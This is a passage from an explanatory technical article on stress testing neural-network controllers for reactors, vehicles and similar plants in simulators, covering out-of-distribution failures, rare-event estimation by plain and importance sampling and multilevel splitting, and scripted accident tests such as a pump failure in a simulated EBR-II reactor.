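# Stress testing machine-learning controllers against rare accidents in high-fidelity simulators

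## Learned controllers, plant simulators and accident scenarios

A controller reads measurements from a machine and sets the machine's inputs, such as how far a valve opens or how hard the brakes press. Engineers call the machine the plant, whether it is a car, a reactor or a single cooling loop. In a conventional controller, a person writes the rule that turns measurements into actions. In a learned controller, a computer fits the rule by adjusting the parameters of a function, usually a neural network, until its actions match recorded examples or score well over many simulated runs. Stress testing a learned controller means running it in conditions that might make it fail, such as a seized pump, a false sensor reading or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and recording what happens to the plant.

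Most of this testing happens in simulators. Serious accidents are rare, so a tester may wait decades for one on a real plant, and staging one can wreck the plant or kill people. In a simulator, testers can immediately restore an earlier state and try a different controller, which they cannot do with a damaged reactor core. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles accept simulation particularly for scenarios that are difficult to test on a track or a road, though a manufacturer cannot win approval on simulation alone.

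Engineers can formally verify some properties of small neural networks by mathematical proof instead of testing, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*). Testers treat controllers this large as black boxes, feeding them inputs and watching the outputs.

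### A pump, a network and a temperature limit

In an invented example, a pump drives coolant round a loop past hot nuclear fuel. Once a second, a neural network receives the coolant's temperature, its flow rate and the reactor's power, and outputs one number, the pump speed. Running the pump slowly saves electricity and reduces wear, but running it too slowly lets the fuel overheat. The failure criterion, the measurable condition that counts as failure, is a fuel temperature above a fixed limit at any moment. The network receives no measurement of the fuel temperature, but a tester can read it directly from the simulator.

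Real projects come close to this. In *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a neural network learns by trial and error to adjust the pump speed of a simulated hydroelectric storage plant. It makes one decision a second during an hour-long test.

The network runs in closed loop, so its actions change the plant and therefore the readings it receives next. If it sets the wrong pump speed and the coolant gets hotter as a result, it has to respond to the higher temperature. When an engineer scores the network against a log of past readings instead, a wrong pump speed has no effect on the next line of the log.

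A conventional choice for the same job is a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative). It takes the error e, the gap between the measured coolant temperature and its target, and computes

u = K₁·e + K₂·∫e dt + K₃·de/dt

where u is the change in pump speed. The first term reacts to the present error, the second to error that has built up over time and the third to how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes the three constants. Someone who has only ever watched this controller handle an error of 5 degrees can still work out its first term at 40 degrees: eight times as large, until the pump reaches full speed. Nobody can read a neural network's response off its parameters in that way.

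A controller can respond predictably and still perform poorly. In *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025), a PID controller with a single fixed gain became less reliable as the reactor manoeuvre grew larger. Its median error was 7.08%, against 0.31% for the learned controller. However, a single fixed gain is a weak baseline, and the result holds only for the range of conditions the researchers sampled. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) provides evidence from a real machine. Its learned controller followed a varying speed command with a delay of about 1.3 seconds, against 3.8 seconds for a PID controller. Over a full production cycle, two of the three PID tunings came close to the learned controller, but with much larger swings in engine demand.

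### Outside the training range

A controller's training range is the set of conditions it met during training. Good results inside that range are weak evidence of how the controller will perform outside it. *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2026) demonstrates this on a simulated pressurized water reactor following a changing demand for power. Networks were trained to imitate a slower controller that plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at each step. A run failed if the power imbalance between the two halves of the core strayed more than 5% from its reference value.

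The four network designs stayed within the limit 94 to 97% of the time on average in 500 new runs of 48 simulated hours, drawn from the same generator as the training data. The researchers then altered the generator so that the demand could reverse direction at short notice, which it had never done in training. The networks stayed within the limit only 10 to 26% of the time in 175 of these runs. The researchers had kept only runs that the planning controller could handle, so a safe course of action existed in all 175.

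Beja-Battais and colleagues also tried a fallback, a second controller that takes over when the learned one is not trusted. Software simulated each proposed sequence of actions ahead of time and switched to the planning controller if the sequence would break the limit. Success on the reversed demands rose to between 98.5 and 98.7%. They acknowledge that the check depends on an accurate simulation model. In these tests, the plant was also simulated.

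New test runs are therefore not enough to test unfamiliar conditions. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026), which applies the same method to reactor control, acknowledges that its test scenarios, though unseen, came from the same distribution as the training scenarios and so did not strictly test conditions outside it.

Part of the explanation is that training picks the parameters with the lowest average error over the training data, and that average does not directly constrain the network's output where there are no data. In the cooling loop, coolant temperature and reactor power rise and fall together in normal operation, so a network that responds only to power passes every ordinary test. When a filter clogs, the temperature climbs while the power stays level, and the network does not adjust the pump.

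The closed loop adds a second difficulty, which Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, works out mathematically. Engineers usually collect training data while some other controller is running the plant. Once the network takes part, its errors push the plant into different states. Near normal operation, Lippi approximates the lasting shift in the plant's state as

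Δx ≈ (I − Φ)⁻¹ Λ Δθ

Here Δθ is the error in the network's parameters, Λ converts it into a push on the plant, I is the identity matrix and Φ describes how much of a deviation remains from one time step to the next. With a single state variable, Φ = 0.5 doubles the push and Φ = 0.95 multiplies it by twenty, so a loop that settles slowly can turn a small fitting error into a large excursion. The derivation assumes that a conventional controller stays in place to keep the loop stable, and it holds only for small deviations, whereas an accident may involve much larger ones. Lippi also points out that a well-controlled plant hardly moves, so its readings contain little information about how it behaves when disturbed.

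### One test run, step by step

A test of the cooling-loop network might go as follows.

1. **Initial state.** The tester loads a starting condition: full power, pump at 80% speed, all temperatures steady.
2. **Disturbance.** Sixty seconds in, the simulator makes the pump deliver only 60% of the flow that its speed should produce.
3. **Sensor reading.** The simulator works out what the instruments would show. The coolant thermometer lags by a few seconds and reads two degrees low.
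4. **Action.** The network turns those readings into a new pump speed, say 84%.
5. **Plant update.** The simulator advances the physics by one second. Heat builds up and the fuel gets three degrees hotter. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat, with or without a fresh disturbance, until the run ends.
6. **Verdict.** A program compares the highest fuel temperature in the run with the limit.

In the notation of Corso and colleagues, steps 2 to 5 become s′ = f(s, x), where s is the current state, x is the disturbance and s′ is the next state. The controller is part of f because it stays fixed throughout the test. From a given starting state, the list of disturbances determines the whole run, so choosing a test means choosing that list. Typical disturbances include sensor noise, weather and the behaviour of other road users, according to Stanford AI Lab's introduction to the subject.

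Software testers call the rule that decides whether a test passes or fails an oracle. *A Roadmap for Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2024) defines a test as a subject, an environment, a task and an oracle. The oracle for the cooling loop is one inequality. Corso and colleagues give a slightly more complex one for aircraft, in which a run fails if two planes are ever within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Both oracles require that a certain bad event never happen, so one recorded run is enough to show a violation. Driving is harder to judge because people disagree about what counts as unsafe short of a collision, and Birchler and colleagues report that safety metrics do not always match human perception.

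A verdict can also include the margin by which a run passed or failed. A run that peaks four degrees below the limit passes, but its narrow margin helps the tester choose which scenarios to try next.

### What a simulator includes

Low-fidelity simulators model only the main physical processes. One example is PCTRAN, a personal-computer program distributed by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that models a generic pressurized water reactor. According to the IAEA's *PCTRAN Generic Pressurized Water Reactor Simulator Exercise Handbook* (2019), it comes with 12 stored initial states and 20 system malfunctions, and runs at up to 16 times real-time speed. In one exercise, the user trips a reactor coolant pump and follows the loss of flow. The handbook rules out using the program for safety analysis.

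Research models can be simpler and much faster. The reactor model in Beja-Battais and colleagues' study had 22 state variables and divided the core into six slices from top to bottom. Simulating 48 hours of operation with a learned controller took about 20 seconds, more than 8,000 times faster than real time, so large test campaigns take little computing time. However, these tests cannot reveal failures that depend on parts of the reactor the model leaves out.

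A high-fidelity simulator models the plant's physics, sensors and timing in detail. For the cooling loop, it might include local boiling of the coolant, a pump that coasts down after losing power, valves that take time to move and messages that arrive late. Each addition increases computing time. Birchler and colleagues note that simulation requiring little computation may produce unrealistic behaviour, while realistic simulation limits how much a tester can explore. They list gear backlash, sensor delay and reflections in camera images among the things that are hard to reproduce in robot simulators. Such omissions contribute to the reality gap, the difference between a simulated run and the same run on the real plant. Fidelity also varies within a single simulator, so a driving simulator may render a street realistically but model the tyres crudely.

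The nuclear industry's most complete simulators are full-scope simulators, which the IAEA's *Development, Use and Maintenance of Nuclear Power Plant Simulators* (2021) defines as a detailed model of one particular plant's main systems together with a replica of its control room. One reason for matching each simulator to its plant is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where operators had trained on a simulator that differed significantly from their own control room. The IAEA counts this difference among the accident's contributing factors. A draft guide by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Nuclear Power Plant Simulation Facilities for Use in Operator Training* (2022), quotes the American rule on performance testing, which compares a simulator with "actual or predicted" plant performance. Predicted performance matters for accidents because few plants have real accident data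 to compare against.

A neural network does not need the replica control room that a full-scope simulator provides for human operators, so an engineering simulator is the more natural tool for testing a learned controller. The IAEA describes engineering simulators as similar in modelling scope to full-scope simulators, but without the physical panels. It also lists closed-loop control and automation among the uses of nuclear simulators beyond training.

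### Putting real parts in the loop

A tester can replace parts of the simulation with their real counterparts. The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) surveys the main arrangements for automated vehicles, and the same arrangements apply to other plants.

In software-in-the-loop testing, the controller's actual program runs on an ordinary computer against a simulated plant. This catches coding errors, and the test can run as fast as the simulator allows. Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real hardware, typically the control computer that will go into service, to the simulated plant. For the cooling loop, the engineer would wire that computer to a machine that generates the electrical signals of thermometers and flow meters. A calculation that takes too long or a message that arrives late can then cause a failure, as it would in operation. However, the simulated plant must run in real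 time to work with the hardware, so the test can't be sped up.

ASAM's *Abbreviations*, a glossary from an automotive standards body, defines vehicle-in-the-loop testing as a method "with a real vehicle under test". The car, with its real brakes, tyres and steering, might drive round an empty track while a computer feeds its sensors simulated traffic and hazards, such as a child running into the road.

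### What a tester can ask for

Corso and colleagues separate three goals, and a result for one does not answer the others.

Falsification is the search for any run in which the controller fails. For the cooling loop, it might find a case where the thermometer reads 15 degrees low for three minutes while the power jumps twice. An engineer can replay that run and fix the weakness behind it, but the run doesn't show how often such failures happen. If a search finds nothing, the controller may be safe or the search may have been poor. Stanford AI Lab says more research is needed on how confident to be in a controller's safety when a search finds no failures.

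A tester may instead want to find the most likely failure, meaning the most probable list of disturbances that ends in failure. This might be a single stuck flow meter during an ordinary evening rise in demand, which deserves attention before less likely combinations of disturbances.

The third goal is to estimate the probability of failure, the share of runs that would fail if disturbances occurred at their natural rates. Corso and colleagues consider this the important figure for acceptance and certification. Estimating it takes very many runs when failures are rare.

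The second and third goals need a disturbance model, which is a probability distribution over what can go wrong or vary in a run. Some of its numbers can come from data, such as pump failure rates from maintenance records and the size of sensor errors from calibration tests. For events that nobody has recorded, experts have to estimate the numbers. Researchers often just choose a plausible range. In the pumped-storage study, for example, each change in demand during the normal test scenario was equally likely to fall anywhere between −8 and +8 megawatts, which the researchers describe as typical of market conditions.

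Such choices can affect the estimate more than anything else. Suppose that in any given hour the cooling loop's pump fails with probability 1 in 100,000 and its thermometer with probability 1 in 10,000, and that the network can handle either fault alone but not both. If the faults are independent, both occur in the same hour with probability 1 in a billion. If the pump and thermometer share a power supply that fails once in a million hours and disables both, the true probability is about a thousand times higher, and running more simulations will not reveal the mistake. The choice of power demand model had a large effect on the results for the reactor networks of Beja-Battais and colleagues, which failed in 3 to 6% of runs with one model and 74 to 90% with the other.

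## How many simulated runs a rare failure requires

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is plain Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing disturbances at random from the disturbance model, simulating many runs and counting the failures. It requires no knowledge of how the controller works, but when failures are rare, almost every run passes and adds very little information.

### Plain random sampling

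Suppose a controller fails with probability p in each of N independent runs. It passes all of them with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure probability that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

Beja-Battais and colleagues tested their reactor networks on 500 new runs drawn from the training distribution. If a network had passed all 500, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability would still have been 0.6%, because the bound after N runs without a failure is about 3/N. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a million runs therefore takes about three million runs without a failure. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/N.

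In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) say that at least 1/ε runs are needed to show that a failure probability is below ε. In their example, a company that decides one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving would have to test-drive its car for at least 100 million miles. A car that averages one crash per 100 million miles still has a 37% chance of covering that distance without a crash, so 95% confidence that the crash rate is lower requires about 300 million crash-free miles.

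Estimating p takes more runs than bounding it. The tester divides the number of failures by N, which gives an estimate with variance p(1 − p)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the typical error as a fraction of the true value:

relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(Np))

If a controller fails in one run per million on average, estimating that rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 million runs, of which about 100 fail. The accuracy of the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of failures. With only four failures, the error is about 50%, however many runs it took to collect them.

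The simplified reactor model in the Beja-Battais study took about 20 seconds to simulate 48 hours. At that speed, 100 million runs would take 63 years on one processor, or a little over three weeks on a thousand. With a high-fidelity simulator that needs an hour per run, the same number of runs would take 11 years on a thousand processors.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing dangerous disturbances more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. Let P(x) be the probability density of a disturbance x under the disturbance model, and let F(x) equal 1 if x makes the controller fail and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is the average of F over P. Multiplying and dividing by a second density, Q(x), leaves it unchanged:

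p = ∫ F(x) P(x) dx = ∫ F(x) [P(x)/Q(x)] Q(x) dx

The right-hand side is an average over disturbances drawn from Q. The tester can therefore draw x₁ to x_N from Q, simulate each one and calculate

p̂ = (1/N) Σ F(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), where w(x) = P(x)/Q(x)

If Q produces a certain gust of wind a thousand times as often as P does, a failure in that gust counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average for any Q that can produce every failure P can, but a poor choice of Q makes it less precise.

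Take a single disturbance, such as a thermometer error, that follows a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The controller fails whenever the disturbance exceeds 4.75, which has a probability of about 1.02 in a million. The tester chooses a Q of the same width centred on 4.75, so that half of all runs fail. The weight works out as

w(x) = exp(−4.75x + 11.28)

A failure right at the threshold counts as 0.0000126 of a failure, and one at 5.75 counts for about a hundredth of that. The average squared result of a run is about 6.60 × 10⁻¹², and p² is about 1.03 × 10⁻¹². Their ratio minus one, about 5.4, is the relative variance of a single run. The relative standard error of N runs is therefore √(5.4/N), which falls to 10% at about 540 runs. Plain sampling needs about 180,000 times as many runs to reach the same error.

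The best possible Q would produce only failures, each in proportion to its probability under P. Every weight would then equal p, so a single run would give p exactly. Constructing that Q requires knowing p and every failure in advance, so practical methods try to approximate it.

In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) used adaptive stress testing, in which a learning program searches for the likeliest disturbances that cause a failure. They then centred the sampling distribution Q on the disturbances it found. On a simplified runway problem with an exact failure probability of 4.02 × 10⁻¹³, ten million samples gave an estimate of 3.25 × 10⁻¹³ with a standard error of 1.38 × 10⁻¹³. Plain sampling would need more than ten trillion runs for similar precision. The estimate could be checked against an exact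 answer because the problem was simple enough to solve on paper, which is never true of a full plant simulator.

### Failures that the sampler misses

Suppose the controller in the Gaussian example also fails when the disturbance falls below −5. This adds 0.29 in a million to the failure probability, for a total of 1.30 in a million. The sampler centred on 4.75 produces a value below −5 only about once in 10²² runs, so the tester will almost certainly never see one. The estimate therefore stays near 1.02 in a million, about 22% below the true probability.

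The tester cannot tell from the results that anything is wrong. The calculated standard error is still 10%, because it is based on the spread of the results the sampler produced. The method is also still mathematically right on average, since a failure at −5 would have a weight of about 1.6 quadrillion and make up for all the misses, but no one will run enough simulations to sample one.

A tester who knows about both regions can centre half the runs on each, and about 740 runs then give a 10% error. The difficulty is finding the second region. Helal and Elvira (2025) warn in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* that methods which repeatedly adjust a single Q towards the failures found so far can end up sampling mostly one region. Their own method instead adapts a set of sampling distributions at once.

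Some methods draw part of the sample from the original disturbance model, P. If 10% of the runs come from P, then Q(x) is at least a tenth of P(x) everywhere, so no weight can exceed 10 and a single run can't dominate the estimate. In the Gaussian example, however, the runs drawn from P would produce a failure below −5 only about once in every 35 million total runs.

Deliberate exploration is more useful when the disturbances have few dimensions. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a fast statistical model to the completed runs and uses it to choose the next ones. Some of the new runs explore unfamiliar conditions, some refine the boundary between passing and failing, and the rest sample likely failures. On a two-dimensional test problem with two separate failure regions and a budget of 90 runs,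 runs that only refined the boundary gave an average error of 94%, while combining all three kinds gave 3.6%. Exploration alone gave an error of 4.4% but found far fewer failures for engineers to study.

A two-dimensional space is easier to cover than an hour of plant operation, in which every second can bring a new disturbance. When the system under test is deterministic, Moss and colleagues also calculate the final probability from the fast model, so the estimate omits any failure region that the model missed.

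### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting makes use of the fact that many accidents develop gradually. In the cooling loop, the fuel has to pass through a series of lower temperatures before it reaches the limit. The tester picks six temperatures, the last of which is the limit itself, and writes the failure probability as a product:

p = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Here p₁ is the probability of reaching the first temperature, p₂ is the probability of reaching the second after reaching the first, and so on. If there are six such probabilities and each is 0.1, their product is one in a million, but none of them is hard to estimate.

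The tester starts 1,000 runs and saves the state of each one that reaches the first temperature, perhaps 100 of them. The tester then starts 1,000 new runs from randomly chosen copies of these states, with fresh disturbances. About 100 of these runs reach the second temperature, and the tester repeats the process up to the limit. The estimated probability of reaching the limit is the product of the six success rates.

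A stage with M runs has a relative variance of (1 − pₖ)/(pₖM), as in plain sampling. López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, gives the usual approximation for the whole procedure, which adds up the stages as if they were independent:

relative variance ≈ Σ (1 − pₖ)/(pₖM) = 6 × 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.054

The square root is 0.23, so 6,000 partial runs give an error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million runs for the same error, and 6,000 plain runs would most likely contain no failures.

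The stages are not independent, because many of the copies share a history. All the runs that reach the limit may descend from two or three early ones, in which case the real error is larger than 23%. Repeating the whole procedure several times from new starting runs measures the error more accurately.

Splitting requires a simulator that can save the complete state of a run, including sensor delays, messages in transit and any memory inside the controller, and restart from it with new random numbers. With the same random numbers, every copy would repeat the original run. López expects most simulators that advance in time steps or from event to event to meet these requirements. Hardware-in-the-loop tests usually can't, because the tester would have to return a real control computer to the same instant as the simulated plant.

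When only the starting conditions are random, testers can use a related method called subset simulation. As Helal and Elvira describe it, the method generates new starting conditions by taking random steps from those that reached the previous level. Successive samples are again related to each other.

The levels must also track real progress towards failure. In a simulated cooling loop, a run with a frozen thermometer and an ordinary fuel temperature may be closer to an accident than a run with working instruments and hotter fuel. Levels based on fuel temperature alone would discard the first run and copy the second. Adding the size of the thermometer error to the measure would help, but only a tester who already suspects that kind of accident would think to add it.

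### Two learned controllers with known failure rates

Uesato and colleagues compared importance sampling with plain sampling on two learned controllers whose failure rates they could measure independently. One controller drove a simulated car and failed if the car hit a wall. The other kept a simulated humanoid standing and failed if the humanoid fell over. The tester chose the starting conditions (the shape of the track or the initial posture) but could not control the random variation during a run.

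The humanoid controller fell about once in 110,000 runs after about 300,000 training runs. That left too few failures to learn which postures were dangerous. Each run also gave only a pass or a fail, so there was no graded score to guide a method such as splitting. A second network was therefore trained on records from earlier in training, when weaker versions of the same controller fell more often. It predicted h(x), the probability of failure from starting condition x.

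Because the same starting condition can lead to either outcome, the best Q differs from the ideal described earlier. The average squared result of a run is ∫ P(x)² h(x)/Q(x) dx, and the density that minimises it is

Q(x) ∝ P(x) √h(x)

Taking the square root spreads the runs more widely across the starting conditions than sampling in proportion to the failures would. The two rules would agree if each starting condition always led to a pass or always led to a failure, because h would then be either 0 or 1.

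The researchers counted an estimate as accurate if it was within a factor of three of the true probability. To be accurate 95% of the time, plain sampling needed 11,000 runs for the driving controller and importance sampling needed 750. For the humanoid, plain sampling needed 510,000 runs and importance sampling needed 15,000. The researchers established the true probabilities separately, with 5 million plain runs for driving and 20 million for the humanoid.

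This is good evidence that the estimator worked on these two controllers and covered different kinds of failure. The target was modest, though, since plain sampling gets within a factor of three after only about five failures. The same check on a controller that fails once in a billion runs would need far more than the 20 million or more plain runs used here, and even that many would be impractical for such a controller.

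The method depends on weaker versions of the controller failing in ways related to how the finished one fails. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it is insufficient when the failures look nothing alike. This could happen if training removes the common failures but leaves a rare one that the weaker versions never ran long enough to encounter. As a precaution, the researchers suggest running plain sampling in parallel and using its result if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the number of simulated runs.

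The estimates also helped in choosing between controllers. Among 50 versions of the humanoid controller saved during training, 36 never failed under plain sampling, so the tester had no basis for choosing among them. With importance sampling, the tester quickly found failures in the weak versions and picked a version more than three times as reliable.

### Crash rates of driving software

A run in traffic contains thousands of random decisions by other road users. The weight of the run is a product with one factor for each decision:

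w = Π P(uₖ|sₖ)/Q(uₖ|sₖ)

where uₖ is what the other road users do at step k and sₖ is the traffic situation at that moment. Small changes to every decision would ruin the estimate. If 1,000 independent factors each have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the relative variance of their product is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1, or about 21,000. Practical methods therefore leave nearly all the traffic unchanged, which gives a factor of 1, and alter one vehicle at a few critical moments.

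*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2023 technique called dense reinforcement learning, which uses data only from critical moments to train surrounding vehicles to make dangerous moves. On a simulated two-lane highway, estimating the crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 tests on average with the trained traffic, compared with 190 million with natural traffic. The formula for plain sampling also gives 190 million for a 90% confidence interval and the observed rate of 1.58 crashes per ten million tests.

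The missing-failure problem also appeared in one variant in the 2023 work, where the vehicles learned from the increasingly dangerous traffic they were creating. Although crashes became much more frequent during training, the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low.

Sun and colleagues used TeraSim, an open-source traffic simulator from the University of Michigan, to test the open-source driving system Autoware Universe. From about 6,000 runs, they estimated 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, about 2,000 times their figure for human drivers. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested the same software on simulated streets and roundabouts. From about 3,500 runs, they estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

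The two studies share many researchers and methods, but their ratios differ by a factor of two. Part of the difference comes from the human baseline, which was 1.86 crashes per million miles in the first study and 3.00 in the second. Neither paper explains why the figures changed. Either ratio supports the conclusion that this software crashed far more often than people do in the simulated traffic.

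A crash rate of 3 per thousand miles is too high to test the estimator hard, because plain sampling would reach a 10% error after about 33,000 simulated miles. For a car as safe as a human driver, plain sampling would need about 33 million miles, and importance sampling becomes essential only at crash rates that low.

Both studies gave the software the true positions of surrounding objects instead of simulated camera images. Autoware's neural networks mainly interpret sensor data, so the published crash rates mostly reflect the performance of its conventionally written planning software. Liu and colleagues also excluded runs in which the car got stuck on the route.

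Liu and colleagues choose the critical moments, and which vehicle to alter, by estimating the chance of a crash. For this estimate, they also assume that a model of human driving can stand in for the software under test. Their method may therefore give no extra runs to situations that a person would handle easily but the software would not. These situations still occur at their natural rate, so the simulation would reveal a common weakness but could miss a rare one.

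### From an estimate to a guarantee

The 3/N bound is guaranteed to be wrong at most 5% of the time, whatever the controller's failures look like. A standard error from importance sampling has no such guarantee, because it can be small even when the sampler has missed a whole region of failures.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a bound that holds for a finite number of weighted runs. They draw a fixed share of the runs from the original disturbance model, which limits every weight to a maximum W. With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is then at most

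p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

where V is the variance of the weighted results. A well-chosen Q reduces V and with it the second term. The third term doesn't depend on what the runs find. At 95% confidence it is at least 8.6/N, since W is always greater than 1. This is nearly three times the plain bound for a clean record, so the method can't certify a failure probability of one in a million with fewer than about 8.6 million runs.

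The 540 runs in the Gaussian example give a good estimate only if the tester has located every failure region. A guarantee has to allow for a region the tester doesn't know about. If Q never concentrates on that region, the runs reach it only through the share drawn from the original model, and it takes at least 3/p runs to have a 95% chance of reaching a region of probability p. No formula for combining the results can reduce that number. To certify a very low failure probability with fewer runs, the tester needs other information, such as a proof that part of the disturbance space is safe.

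Dietrich and colleagues tested their bound on controllers that were not learned and that failed fairly often. For a simulated quadrotor with a true failure probability of about 0.0137, a million runs gave an upper bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from plain sampling. On a car-following problem with a failure probability of about 0.0085, their bound also converged faster than the bound from plain sampling. The third term is negligible at these rates, so the method's advantage does not extend to the rare failures that make plain sampling impractical.

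### Dependence on the disturbance model

All of these methods calculate the failure probability under P, so any mistake in P, such as overlooking the shared power supply in the cooling loop, carries over to their estimates. Rare failures usually come from extreme disturbances, the part of P where observations are scarcest.

In the Gaussian example, if the true standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1, the probability of exceeding 4.75 rises almost eightfold, from 1.02 to 7.9 in a million. The shape of the distribution matters even more. A Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom looks much like a Gaussian near the centre but has heavier tails. When it is scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the probability of exceeding 4.75 is about 1 in 1,200, roughly 800 times the Gaussian figure. Under either distribution, a thousand recorded disturbances would contain fewer than one above 4.75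 on average, so they give almost no direct evidence about which probability is right.

Moss and colleagues had to choose a distribution of approach angles and distances to estimate how often a neural network would fail to detect a runway in simulated camera images. They assumed that the angles follow a Gaussian with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and they gave more weight to short distances from the runway. They say historical flight data would make the estimate more accurate.

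One response is sensitivity analysis, in which the tester repeats the estimate under several plausible disturbance models. With importance sampling, this takes little computation, because changing P changes only the weights. The tester can reuse the 540 runs from the Gaussian example to get an estimate for a standard deviation of 1.1, with an error of about 9%. This doesn't work for the heavy-tailed distribution, because its density falls so much more slowly than Q's that the weights grow without limit and the variance of the estimate is infinite. The tester would have to choose a wider Q and run the simulator again.

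The range of answers from a sensitivity analysis is more informative than a single figure with a small standard error. Choosing between a factor of 8 and a factor of 800 still requires evidence about the disturbances.

Driving has more of this evidence than most fields. Liu and colleagues gave each simulated driver a probability of briefly ignoring other vehicles, traffic lights or signs, and tuned these probabilities to Michigan crash records from 2016 to 2021. The simulated drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. Crash types and locations also resembled those in real data.

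The close match shows that the tuning worked, but it is not an independent test because the researchers compared the simulation with the same kind of data they had used to adjust it. Checking the simulation against a city or period left out of the tuning would be more convincing. They also had no real data for a direct comparison of ordinary traffic, including its density, speeds and waiting times at lights, although these determine how often a car meets a dangerous situation.

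Crash records also come mostly from traffic between human drivers. A driving system may brake or hesitate in ways that people do not, and other drivers may respond with mistakes that are rare in the records. Sun and colleagues found a simulated case in which the car stopped hard for a vehicle cutting in, then pulled away so slowly that another vehicle hit it from behind. Researchers can't determine from records of human traffic how often real drivers would make that mistake behind such a car. Reactors have had too few serious accidents to calibrate against at all.

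An estimate is more reliable for choosing between versions of a controller than for claiming a particular failure rate in service, because the comparison depends less on the disturbance model. If a tester compares two controllers under the same disturbance model P, an error that affects both equally cancels out, but an error in a disturbance that only one of them handles badly still distorts the result.

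Events missing from P and errors in the simulator's physics each add a further term to the true failure probability. Suppose one real run in 10,000 involves an event missing from P, and the controller fails in 1% of those runs. That alone adds one failure per million runs, as much as the entire estimate in the earlier examples. Simulation under P can't measure this contribution, so the evidence has to come from real operation. By the 3/N rule, it takes about 30,000 real runs without such an event to show at 95% confidence that these events affect fewer than one run in 10,000.

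## Tests on scripted accidents

In a scripted test, experts choose the accidents in advance, and the controller passes or fails each simulated run. The test needs no disturbance model and does not estimate how often such accidents happen.

The choice usually starts with a hazard analysis, a structured search for ways a system could cause harm. For the cooling loop, an engineer might start from overheated fuel and work backwards. The fuel overheats if too little coolant flows past it, which would happen if the network raised the pump speed too late. The network is more likely to be late if the pump fails quickly or the thermometer lags, so the speed of the pump failure and the lag of the thermometer become test parameters.

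The engineer then sets a range for each parameter and picks a few values within it. Five speeds of pump failure, four sizes of flow loss, three thermometer lags and three power levels make a grid of 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180 scripts. The simulator runs all of them, and a program compares the peak fuel temperature in each run with a limit fixed beforehand. Someone who sets the limit after seeing the results can easily choose one that the controller meets.

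A grid gives every combination equal weight, but slow, partial pump failures may be a hundred times as common as sudden, total ones. So if the network passes 171 of the 180 runs, its 95% pass rate isn't its chance of handling a real pump failure.

### A pump failure in a simulated reactor

The Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC) uses neural networks to advise reactor operators during an accident. *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2020) tests an early version on a simulation of the Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a sodium-cooled American reactor that closed in 1994. Two pumps drive liquid sodium through the reactor's core. In the scripted accident, one pump slows steadily to half its normal speed over 50 seconds, and NAMAC can respond by speeding up the other.

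The reactor's history supports this choice of accident. *Development of A Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System for Advanced Reactors* (Lin, 2022) lists several occasions between 1963 and 1970 when a sodium pump jammed or dragged, and includes single-pump failures among the dominant events that could start an accident.

To produce training data, the researchers simulated the accident 1,024 times. They combined 32 final speeds for the healthy pump with 32 fuel temperatures at which it would start to speed up. Only the pump's response varied between runs, not the accident itself.

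NAMAC uses one neural network to estimate the highest temperature in the fuel, which no sensor can measure, from three sodium thermometers. The software then lists the available pump actions, and a second network predicts the peak fuel temperature each would cause. NAMAC recommends the action with the largest margin below 685°C, a limit the researchers set by judgement. If no action stays below the limit, it recommends a scram, the rapid shutdown of the reactor.

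In the main test, ten seconds after the first pump began to slow, NAMAC recommended raising the healthy pump to 150% of normal speed, starting immediately. The fuel peaked at 655.5°C with this advice and at 698.8°C without it. NAMAC had predicted a peak of 664.1°C, a cautious overestimate.

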